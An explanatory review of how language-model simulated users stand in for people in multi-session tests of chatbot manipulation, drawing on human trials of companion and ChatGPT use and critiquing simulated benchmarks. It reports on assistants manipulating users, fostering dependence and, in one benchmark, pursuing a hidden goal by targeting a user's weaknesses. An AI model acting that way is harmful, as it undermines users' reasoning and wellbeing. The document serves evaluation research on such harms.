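# How well language-model simulated users stand in for people in multi-session manipulation tests

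## What a simulated user is and what would make it a valid test subject

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with another AI system. Developers use simulated users to test chatbots without recruiting people, and researchers have begun to use them to study influence that builds up over weeks, which is harder to test. A chatbot that someone consults every day may change what they believe, how much they trust it, or how much they need it. A multi-session manipulation evaluation runs a chatbot, the assistant under test, through many conversations with the same user and measures whether it caused such changes by illegitimate means. Each conversation is a session, which *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines as an uninterrupted period of chat. Results from a simulated user apply to people only to the extent that the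 simulated user changes the way people do.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, write the simulator's task as a probability distribution, P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ). Here uₜ is the user's next message, Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, and Ψ is the persona, which is the information given to the model about the person it plays. The persona may be empty, which gives an average user. It may also be a list of attributes such as age and interests, or the name of a character from the model's training data. The most detailed persona is a record of one real person, including chat logs and documents, which produces a digital twin that a researcher can compare with that person. The formula covers only the user's words and has no term for belief, trust or dependence, so a tester must either find these in the text of the conversation or add variables for them.

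### Why testers simulate people

The most obvious reason to simulate users is cost. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of simulators as stand-ins for human raters, treats conversations with real users as the gold standard but notes that they are expensive. In studies that last weeks, participants must also return on schedule, some drop out, and, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, people who know that researchers log their chats may behave differently. Simulation removes the wait. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 12,960 days of companion chat, equal to about 35 years of daily use by one person.

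The ethical reason is stronger. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold that experimenters may not induce real harm in people, so they measured small, ostensible harms instead. A trial that left people for a month with an assistant built to make them dependent would be much harder to defend, especially with children. Human actors do not solve the problem. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) observe that experts who role-play patients are not really affected by the conversation, so they cannot deteriorate because of it. The same objection applies to a language model. Steenstra and colleagues address it by giving the simulated patient explicit inner states, such as hopelessness on a scale from 1 to 5, which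 the dialogue can raise or lower.

Akbulut and colleagues remain doubtful about testing manipulation on simulated users. They argue that manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their mind, and that such a test can be no better than the simulation.

### One evaluation from prompt to score

The framework of Shen, Li and colleagues, named TSJ for its three modules (Theater, Stage and Judge), contains every part of such an evaluation. The tester first presents the assistant as a product. For adolescents, the product is "Sister Lucy", an emotional-support companion, and six different models are tested in that role. To compare assistants fairly, the tester must use the same simulator for each. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) keeps the simulator model, its prompt templates and its settings fixed for every assistant, although the simulated user's messages still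 adapt to each reply. TSJ assigns different simulator models to different age groups, so differences between age groups may partly reflect the simulator model. GPT-4o simulates users in two of the four age groups and is also one of the six assistants, so in some conversations it plays both roles.

In TSJ, the simulator's prompt contains a persona with a life story, core beliefs, a manner of speaking, an attachment style and an opening scene. Each persona has high-, moderate- and low-vulnerability versions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a safety test with distressed and deluded users, rebuilds the prompt at each turn from role-playing rules, the persona, an instruction on the user's current distress and, where relevant, a delusional belief. Any distress set by the prompt is an input to the test, so it cannot count as an effect of the assistant.

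Language models have trouble playing these roles. The closed-source models that *Lost in Delusion* tried often broke character after a harmful reply and flagged the content. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental-health benchmark, simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely.

A multi-session test has to carry some information from one session to the next. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of assistants' memory, stores three things separately: the state of the world as changed by the assistant's tools, the assistant's memory, and the simulator's memory. After each session, the simulator writes two to four first-person sentences on how the assistant handled its request and updates a short record of its lasting impressions.

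TSJ carries memories and a psychological state from one day to the next. One model condenses the day's chat into a neutral description and, the next morning, retrieves the three most relevant past entries. Another model reads the chat and adjusts variables such as separation anxiety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.2 a day. A third model turns the numbers into an interior monologue, which the simulator receives before the next session. Each session lasts at most seven turns, and the cycle repeats for 30 days. Because of the daily cap, a variable needs at least five days to move from one end of its scale to the other, so some of the gradual change in a simulated month is the designers' choice.

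The tester can then question the simulated user. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students with ADHD, the simulator filled in a symptom questionnaire after turns 3, 6 and 9. The researchers ran each questionnaire on a copy of the conversation and then discarded it, so the questions could not influence later turns. A tester cannot do this with a person, who will remember answering a question about dependence last week.

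Some tests also, or instead, have a judge model read the transcripts. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 assistants with one fixed simulated user and has judges rate each dialogue from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. TSJ's judge scores each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). When a day scores 1 or less, the judge also looks for earlier replies that helped lead to the harm and takes a point off the days when they were given. The final score is the 30-day mean. Three experts rescored 100 episodes, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.79 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This supports the judge's reading of the transcripts but doesn't show whether a real teenager would have produced similar ones. The score also doesn't include the simulated user's own psychological change.

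Akbulut and colleagues found that how often an assistant used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured belief in 1,035 people before and after a conversation and found no correlation between the manipulative strategies identified by automated detectors and the size of the belief shift. A transcript judge can therefore catch an assistant that behaves badly, but showing how the assistant affects people requires measuring the user.

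### Manipulation, and where it shades into persuasion

There is no agreed definition of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the existing proposals along four axes:

- Incentives: training rewards the system for changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Intent: the system acts as if it were planning for that change.
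- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Every axis has cases that are hard to classify. A form that makes organ donation the default relies on people's inertia, yet many consider the result good. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs give a smoker no new information, but few would call them manipulative. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. On their account, someone who knows about the influence is persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't.

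Akbulut and colleagues instead treat manipulation as persuasion that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Honest, or rational, persuasion has open aims and offers evidence that the person can examine and reject. On this view, the process of manipulation is always harmful, even if no bad outcome follows. A companion app that openly pleads with a lonely user to stay online would count as manipulative, because the plea works on loneliness and offers no reason, whereas Carroll and colleagues would not count it because nothing is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) takes a middle position, in which manipulation is often covert but may also work through emotional weakness.

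The account of manipulation based on reasoning suits an evaluation better than the one based on awareness, because a judge can look for bypassed reasoning in a transcript, while a user's awareness is hard to establish. Under either account, a change of belief is not enough to prove manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, and compare it with the change in people who only read information cards.

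### Belief, trust and dependence

Belief is how strongly a person holds a particular claim to be true. Both human studies above measured it with a rating from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Trust is a person's readiness to accept the assistant's word, or act on its advice, without checking. A rise in trust is harmful only if it exceeds what the assistant's reliability justifies. Dependence is feeling a need for the assistant and either being distressed at losing it or having it displace other people and activities.

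These outcomes can change independently. Someone may adopt a false belief from an assistant they open once a month, while someone else may need a nightly chat but think little of the advice. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, codes emotional dependence separately from parasocial trust (trust in the companion's judgement, formed as if within a relationship). In its data, relational harm co-occurred with emotional dependence 25 times and with parasocial trust 21 times. Evidence that a simulator tracks people's beliefs well is therefore not evidence that it tracks the other outcomes.

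### Four levels of agreement

A simulator can be right in some respects and wrong in others, as an invented example shows. A developer tests assistants A, B and C, each with 100 people and 100 simulated users, in one session a week for four weeks. The figures are the average shift towards a false health claim, in points on a 0–100 scale, minus the shift in a control group.

| Assistant | Users | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
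|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A | Simulated | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | People | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | Simulated | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | People | 1 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| C | Simulated | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Ranking agreement means that people and simulators put the assistants in the same order. They do so here in week 4, with C shifting users most and A least. But this is weak evidence, because three assistants can be ordered in only six ways, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

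Effect agreement means that the differences between assistants are the same size in simulated users as in people. C's effect exceeds A's by 13 points in people but by only 4 in simulated users. A developer who blocks any assistant that shifts users by more than 10 points would not block C based on the simulation. Multiplying the simulated effects by a single number would not correct the error, because the simulator overstates A's effect and understates C's.

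Trajectory agreement is the degree to which simulated users and people change at the same pace. Simulated users of C change by nine points in total, eight of them in the first week. People change by fifteen points, with only one in the first week. A developer who relied on the simulated curve would conclude that one session is enough and stop the human test before most of the change had occurred.

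Individual agreement means that a digital twin changes as its own human counterpart does. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people who used C moved by 55 points and the other 80 moved by 5, which gives the average of 15. A set of twins could reproduce that average and spread even if the wrong 20 twins moved by 55 points.

Studies with real participants also show that simulators can match people on one measure but not on another. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl and colleagues matched 391 people with simulated counterparts. When given each person's true starting opinion, five of six models showed no systematic directional bias in the final opinions, but the size of their errors on individuals varied considerably. In the data of Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, models' predictions of belief change correlated with the real changes at about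 0.3 to 0.5, but some models overstated the size of the changes and others understated it. Any such comparison requires people and simulators to see the same material or, in a conversation, talk to the same assistant, as in *PRISM-X* (2026) by Kirk and colleagues.

### Human self-consistency as a ceiling

People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. *PICon* (2026), a framework that cross-examines persona agents, repeats questions to check whether the answers stay the same, and its comparison includes 63 real people and eight agents. Suppose that people who answer a questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, repeat their own answers 80% of the time. This self-consistency rate serves as a ceiling for the twin's accuracy. A twin that matches its person's answers 68% of the time has a normalised accuracy of 68/80, or 85%. Researchers who build agents from long interviews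 report accuracy in this form.

The ratio should be reported with the two percentages used to calculate it. This twin still misses 32 answers in every 100. If 60% of people choose the same option, a program that always picks that option scores 60/80, or 75%, without any information about individuals. A twin can also exceed the ceiling. Someone who says yes at random nine times in ten will repeat an earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always says yes will match them 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 110%.

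In a manipulation test, the ceiling has to be measured in people who did not use the assistant between the two questionnaires. Otherwise, a real change of mind counts as inconsistency, which lowers the ceiling and makes the twin look better.

A change in opinion is also harder to verify than a standing opinion. If a person's rating varies randomly by about 5 points from day to day, the difference between two ratings varies by about 7 (5 × √2), which is more than assistant B's entire effect. Averaging over 100 people reduces the uncertainty to 0.7 points. The developer can therefore establish B's average effect, but can't tell whose ratings B changed unless each person answers many times.

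### What each use requires

Screening is the least demanding use of simulated users. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes the typical case, an A/B test in which simulated users talk to an old and a new version of an assistant and then answer a question about it. To show which version deserves a closer look, simulated users only need to rank the versions as people would, but they must do so for versions as similar as the ones the developer is comparing. A simulator that can tell a reckless assistant from a careful one may still rank two successive releases incorrectly.

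Estimating harm requires effect agreement, because the decision depends on an amount, such as points of false belief or the number of dependent users. A claim about timing requires trajectory agreement as well. Shen, Li and colleagues conclude that a run needs roughly 20 simulated days to reveal delayed risks, a figure that applies to people only if their risks build up at a similar pace. *MatrAIx* (2026), which builds persona agents on a very large scale, calls for stronger validation against long-term human data before anyone uses simulated behaviour in safety assessment.

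Simulated users can identify vulnerable people only if each twin's result agrees with that of the person it simulates, however accurate the average is. In the invented example, a developer who added safeguards for the 20 people whose twins shifted most could protect 20 people whom C barely affected and leave unprotected those who moved by 55 points.

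## Longitudinal studies of people: how users change over weeks with a chatbot

A tester needs repeated measurements of real people over the same period to check whether simulated users change at the right pace. Researchers have collected such measurements in several trials of three or four weeks. These mostly cover loneliness, attachment and dependence, and provide much less information about belief.

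### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial alongside an analysis of how OpenAI's customers use ChatGPT.

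Each participant received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also randomized whether people got personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, got practical ones, such as budgeting, or chose their own topics. This made nine conditions with about 109 people in each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, social contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

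In the revised version of their report, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the experimental conditions on these outcomes. The summary by Phang and colleagues, which predates the revision, reported that voice users fared better than text users on loneliness, dependence and problematic use after adjusting for time spent chatting. But participants decided how long to chat after the researchers had assigned their condition, so the adjustment loses some of the protection of randomisation. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, comparing people with equal talking time removes part of the effect that the trial was meant to detect. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

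In all conditions, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but socialised less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of either change ChatGPT caused. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, for three weeks with a control group that did an activity without a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. The control group played word games, which were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later. Without that control group, it would have been easy to attribute any habit among the companion users to companionship.

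Studies can also compare a chatbot with a person. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which daily texting with a random human peer reduced loneliness more than a highly supportive chatbot did.

### Heavy use

The instructions in the ChatGPT trial called for at least 140 minutes of use in total over the month. Most participants aimed for roughly that minimum, while a few went far beyond it. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users socialised less by the end and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change.

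Nobody randomised how much people used the chatbot, so the correlation has several possible explanations. Chatting may have replaced time with friends, or people whose social lives were already shrinking may have chatted more. Participants who began with less social contact did use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09).

Over the month, social contact tended to rise among people who started with little and fall among those who started with a lot. Phang and colleagues point out that regression to the mean could produce this pattern. Someone who fills in a questionnaire in an unusually bad week will probably score better a month later whatever they do in between. A digital twin built from that one questionnaire might stay at the bad week's level, and this error could look like a failure to respond to the chatbot.

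*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to get closer to cause and effect without an experiment. It matched companion users with similar people and compared how each group's language changed over time. Companion users came to express more grief and focus more on other people in their posts, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching can only account for differences that leave some trace in the data. For example, a bereavement that a user never posted about could lead them both to download a companion and to write about loneliness.

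### Warmth as a dose

The engaging and neutral voices in the ChatGPT trial differed only in the model's instructions, which users can often get a model to ignore. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the assistant's behaviour more tightly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. A multiplier sets the dose, which in this trial ran from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the warmest and most personal).

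The trait was relationship-seeking. At high doses, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have lived experience and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers also tested whether a user could undo the steering by asking the model to behave differently. Even at multipliers stronger than those in the trial, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only a prompt moved by about 4 points.

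The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults representative of the UK population by age, gender and race. They talked to a steered version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

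Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, because research on addiction suggests that people can have one without the other. They measured liking after every conversation by asking how engaging and likeable the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. The table compares all the relationship-seeking versions with all the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on 0–100 scales.

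| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| AI is engaging | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| AI is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Sad that the week's chats are over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, fastest with relationship-seeking AI |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, fastest with relationship-seeking AI |
| Sees the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
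| Intends to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

A test that stopped after one session would have measured an 11-point advantage in engagement for the warm versions, nearly three times the advantage a month later. The difference shrank because people tired of the warm versions and gradually came to like the cold ones. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week increased. A simulated user with a single variable for attachment could not reproduce this result, because liking and wanting moved in opposite directions in the people who talked to warm versions.

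Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Testers can use this result to check whether simulated users rank the chatbot versions in the same order as people. If simulated users simply respond more strongly to more warmth, they will wrongly rank the +1 version first.

The researchers also measured wanting through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the one-month and single-session trials. On average, the warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many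 people also said goodbye to the coldest version. This measure therefore provides weaker evidence for an effect of warmth than the self-reports do.

The chatbot's warmth had no measurable effect on users' emotional health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.05 either way. Users who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

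Giving the AI memory also had little effect on most outcomes, although people clearly noticed it. They rated how well the AI remembered earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 when it had memory and 33 when it didn't. A simulated user that becomes much more attached whenever the assistant recalls a detail from last week would be reacting more strongly than people did.

### People who already have a companion

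Most participants in the UK trial had not used AI for company in the previous year. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed 303 American users of the companion apps Replika or Character.ai. They then invited those with verified chat histories to talk to a new chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot, called Study Bot, ran on GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to listen and respond. Beyond its label and this instruction, it had no name or character, but it could draw on earlier sessions with the same person.

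Each week, participants rated Study Bot on the scales they had used for their own companion. These included how human the chatbot seemed, how much they disclosed to it, how attached they felt, and whether they would be restless without it. The two sets of ratings differed at first, but from the third week the Study Bot ratings moved towards the companion ratings. Participants' views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of Study Bot throughout.

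Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that a plain chatbot can reproduce real companionship in the laboratory. Dropout may also partly explain the result. By the fourth week, 26 of the 110 participants had left, and if they had never warmed to Study Bot, their leaving would have raised the average. The study had no control group, so answering the same questionnaire repeatedly may have contributed too.

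Even so, the strong link between the two ratings is a problem for simulation. These people came to the first session with expectations from months of earlier use, while a simulated user has only the background in its persona. A persona that gives age, interests and attachment style but not previous experience with chatbots omits one of the best predictors in this study.

The study gives less evidence about the order in which companionship develops. Hwang and colleagues propose that people attribute a mind to the chatbot, feel a social bond, open up, and then become attached. They tested this sequence mainly on the survey, where everyone answered all the questions at one time. When they reversed the two middle steps, about half the statistical paths remained significant. The data therefore favour the proposed order but don't rule out the one with those two steps reversed.

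### How long a change of belief lasts

The belief experiments by Akbulut and colleagues and by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues took ratings before and after one conversation, so they cannot show whether a change of mind lasts the week. The two trials by Kirk and colleagues offer a limited test, because they asked whether AI systems are actually conscious, which is a belief about more than the chatbot in question.

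After a month of daily use, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot scored 4.9 points higher on belief in AI consciousness than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding versions. Among people who had only one session, the difference about a month later was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers first asked this group about consciousness at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether one conversation had an effect that faded or never had one. They questioned the daily users at the end of the last session, so they don't know how long the 4.9-point difference lasted.

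Those people changed their minds about AI without the AI arguing for the change. The trial also included direct persuasion in the political conversations, where the model argued for a policy and participants rated their support before and after. Weekly tasks covered moral dilemmas and donations to charity, but Kirk and colleagues have reserved those results for a separate paper. The daily ratings do not necessarily track any one belief over the month, because participants picked topics from a menu of 25 and could choose a different policy each time.

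To measure how long a change in belief lasts, researchers would need to ask people about the same belief before the conversation, right after it, and again after days or weeks without contact. Testers need these measurements because simulated users don't forget on their own. If a simulated user's memory records that it now accepts a claim, it can keep accepting that claim for as long as the record stays in the prompt. The designer has to choose how fast beliefs fade, and only measurements of people can show whether that rate is right.

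### Differences between people

Averages conceal most of what happened in these studies. Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend in liking and a trend in wanting to each participant, then sorted people by the direction of the two trends:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |

The researchers regard the 23% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. Using a warm, relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a cold one led to this pattern in about one more person out of every 23. The increase was one in 11 when the warm version discussed emotional topics and the cold version discussed politics.

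These shares show only the direction of each person's change. A person whose sadness rose by two points over the month is in the same group as one whose sadness rose by forty, so 23% is not the rate of clinical dependence. Comparing simulated users with the table is still a useful test, because they could match the average trend in both variables while all following the same path.

The platform analysis by Phang and colleagues shows an even more uneven pattern. They tracked about 6,000 people for up to three months, each of whom ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Automated classifiers labelled each conversation for signs of emotional use, such as affection or seeking support. Most of these users showed any given sign rarely or never, but the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

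Among users active on at least 14 days, most trends over time were flat or downward, but emotional use kept increasing in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something in the person's life had caused the increase. In a realistic simulated population, most heavy users would not escalate. If every simulated user grows steadily more attached, a developer will overestimate the number of people affected and may still miss how extreme the few real cases are.

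### The shape of change over time

Four weeks should be long enough to show whether change is steady, sudden or temporary, but the way researchers measured and analysed it hides some of this. In the ChatGPT trial, they first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so the starting scores already include any effect of the first few days. Someone who became attached within three days and stayed equally attached would show no change.

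Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress every week and fitted a straight line to it, which rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. In the raw averages, however, most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. The survey item asked whether they were sad that their conversations were finished "this week", which in the last week meant finished for good. Part of the increase may therefore come from the approaching end of the study rather than from attachment that had built up day by day.

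A simulated user would probably miss this rise unless testers told it in the prompt that the conversations were about to end. A simulator with a fixed daily increase in attachment could match the fitted line and still be wrong about when people become distressed. Testers should compare simulated users with the weekly averages, and include the planned shutdown in the simulation if the human participants knew about it.

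### Who leaves, and what the trials leave out

The trials lost very different proportions of their participants.

| Trial | Starting point | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Recruitment | 2,539 | 981 (39%) |
| Hwang and colleagues | First weekly chat | 110 | 84 (76%) |
| Kirk and colleagues, daily use | First conversation | 1,996 | 1,820 (91%) |
| Kirk and colleagues, one session | First session | 1,506 | About 1,300 (87%) |

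The percentages are not fully comparable, because the ChatGPT trial's is measured from recruitment and the others from the first conversation. But after a loss of 61%, the people who finished could differ a lot from those who started. They would look more attached than the whole group was if bored people left, and healthier if distressed people left. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in dropout between their experimental groups, so dropout is less likely to explain the effects of warmth they found, though it could still affect the average trend across all groups.

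All three research teams paid people to take part, and Kirk and colleagues added bonuses for completed weeks. Outside a trial, people who lose interest in a chatbot stop opening it. Payment discourages quitting, and a simulation that brings every user back each morning, as in the 30-day runs by Shen, Li and colleagues, makes it impossible. A multi-session test that never lets users leave will overestimate the exposure of people who would have quit in the first week. To learn how many would quit, a developer needs records of voluntary use that include the people who stopped.

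None of these trials exposed people to a chatbot for more than four weeks, and none used one deliberately built to deceive or exploit them. The platform analysis covers three months, but it tracks change only through labels on conversations, with no repeated measure of how people felt. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues recruited only adults, so their results can't be used to check directly whether simulated adolescents behave like real ones. Even the largest trial is too small to detect rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, about two of the 1,996 people who talked to Kirk and colleagues' model would be affected, too few to distinguish from chance.

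## Long simulated runs with no human comparison

Researchers have gone further with simulated users than in these human trials, using histories of up to 50 sessions, severely ill personas and assistants instructed to steer the user. Four such studies report risks or failures without comparing their simulated users with real ones.

Results from long simulated runs may concern an assistant's conduct or its effect. Conduct is what the assistant says and does, such as encouraging a user to skip meals. The effect is how differently the user ends up than they would have without the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues measure a model's propensity to manipulate separately from its efficacy. Measuring an effect requires a user who responds as people do and a comparison with users who did not have the assistant.

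### Who decides how the simulated user changes

In TSJ, the 30-day companion test by Shen and colleagues, a language model called the director adjusts the simulated user's psychological state each day. It sets the size of each adjustment, up to a daily cap, by applying written criteria to that day's chat rather than using a rate measured in children.

The director also selects the next day's events. Another model writes three possible scenes, using a library that mixes everyday situations with ones meant to provoke the risk under test. The program then runs a simulated race with random noise, and the first scene to reach a threshold becomes the next day's story. Half the time, a scene's speed depends on how strongly it appeals to the character and how much the character's self-control holds them back, and otherwise the program draws the speed at random. A simulated child may therefore become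 more anxious because of the story, and TSJ has no control run without an assistant to show how much of the change the assistant caused.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests assistants on 2,400 user histories that follow a schedule of belief changes set in advance. Each history has 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values or products. At each step, the schedule determines whether the user's belief stays the same, changes because of new evidence, contradicts an earlier statement or comes under pressure without evidence. Trained annotators wrote 960 of the histories, and a language model generated the other 1,440.

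Seven models then read the transcripts and estimated what the user believed. This tests how well a model can infer beliefs from a transcript, which matters to a tester choosing a judge. When GPT-4o could retrieve earlier sessions, its average error after new evidence was 17% of the size of the user's actual change. Myakala and colleagues also conclude that current models measurably reinforce users' beliefs over time, but this design cannot show that because the seven models never talked to the user.

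*CogManip* uses GPT-4o to play the user in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a pension product or deciding on a career. The assistant receives a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. The user's prompt sets a 30–60% probability of wavering each time the assistant targets a weakness. A simulator that followed this instruction exactly would waver at least once in three such attempts 66–94% of the time, however clumsy the assistant was. Each conversation lasts only four turns, so the benchmark can't show whether any change persists.

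By contrast, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) kept their simulated users consistent in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate nine personas with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the misogynistic beliefs of the incel community. Each persona exchanged 40 getting-acquainted messages with the companion app Replika before starting scenarios of up to 15 turns. A second copy of Gemini scored each message for consistency with the persona, the scenario and the recent conversation before the app received it. About a quarter of the messages scored below 0.8 out of 1 and were sent back for rewriting. This keeps a persona recognisable, but it could also remove signs that the person was recovering or getting worse.

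Without a human comparison, a tester may be unable to tell whether a simulated user changed because of the assistant or for some unrelated reason. Steenstra and colleagues, who limited their simulated therapy to four sessions, warn that in longer runs a simulated patient may drift towards the underlying model's agreeable default, which a tester could mistake for recovery.

### What settled after 140 turns

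TSJ tests six assistants on 24 risks, with three personas per risk, for a total of 432 runs of 30 days each, or 12,960 simulated person-days. Shen and colleagues report that the risk estimate becomes stable only after 140 turns, or 20 days at the maximum of seven turns a day.

The estimate is the share of runs in which the assistant's average safety score so far is at least as high as its score on day 1. It falls from 100% on day 1 to about 47% on day 30, but only 1.39 percentage points of that drop come after day 20. Shen and colleagues interpret the decline as evidence that short tests miss risks that emerge later.

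But the share can fall even if the assistant never gets worse. For example, an assistant might score 4 on 80% of days and 3 on the rest, at random, throughout the month. A run that begins with a 4 falls below its starting level at the first 3 and can never recover, because 4 is the maximum. A run that begins with a 3 always stays at or above its starting level. The share of runs at or above their starting level on day t is therefore 0.2 + 0.8ᵗ, or 31% on day 10, 21% on day 20 and 20% on day 30. This curve also flattens by about day 20, although the assistant is equally safe all month.

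Some of the published results fit this explanation. GPT-5 had the highest overall safety score but the second-lowest share of runs at or above their starting level on day 30, at 43.1%. A similar pattern appears across age groups:

| Age of simulated user | Model playing the user | Assistants' mean safety score (0–4) | Share of runs at or above day-1 score, averaged over the month |
|---|---|---|---|
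| 3–6 | GPT-4o | 2.91 | 55.3% |
| 7–13 | Qwen-Max | 3.17 | 54.5% |
| 14–18 | Llama-4-Maverick | 3.17 | 51.3% |
| 19–29 | GPT-4o | 2.64 | 56.1% |

The two age groups with the highest safety scores show the most apparent deterioration. This would happen if more of their runs began near the top of the scale, though the deterioration could also be real. Comparing the average daily score in the first and last weeks would be a more direct test. The table also shows that GPT-4o played the users in the two groups where assistants seemed least safe, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of age from the choice of simulator.

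Even if the deterioration is real, a stable estimate can be wrong about people. Shen and colleagues measured stability by how much further the curve fell by day 30, so a risk that first appears on day 45 could not affect the result. More simulated days reduce random variation, but they do not correct an error the simulator makes every day. Suppose simulated teenagers state their distress openly while real teenagers only hint at it. If the assistant responds well to open distress but misses hints, its safety score will be too high no matter how long the simulation runs.

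### What the researchers validated

Each study includes some validation, but mostly of the personas' plausibility or the scoring. For TSJ, Shen and colleagues used expert-guided screening to choose which model would play each age group, looking for suitable language and plausible behaviour. They say they want personas faithful to a developmental stage and do not claim to represent the population. But testing whether a persona behaves like a six-year-old would still require data from real children.

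Juneja and Lomidze asked a clinical psychologist to choose the most suitable description for each persona. They then had the simulator fill in clinical questionnaires in character, and every persona scored in the severe or clinical range for its condition. These scores show that the model interpreted the description correctly, but not that a person with the condition would write similar messages to Replika. Juneja and Lomidze describe their method as suited to "controlled stress testing rather than replicating real users".

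Their validation of the harm labels is also weaker than it looks. GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's replies as harmful or harmless and agreed with human labels on 86.8% of a sample of 250. It labelled 15.2% of replies in the whole dataset as harmful. If humans labelled a similar share of the sample as harmful, calling every reply harmless would have matched their labels about 85% of the time.

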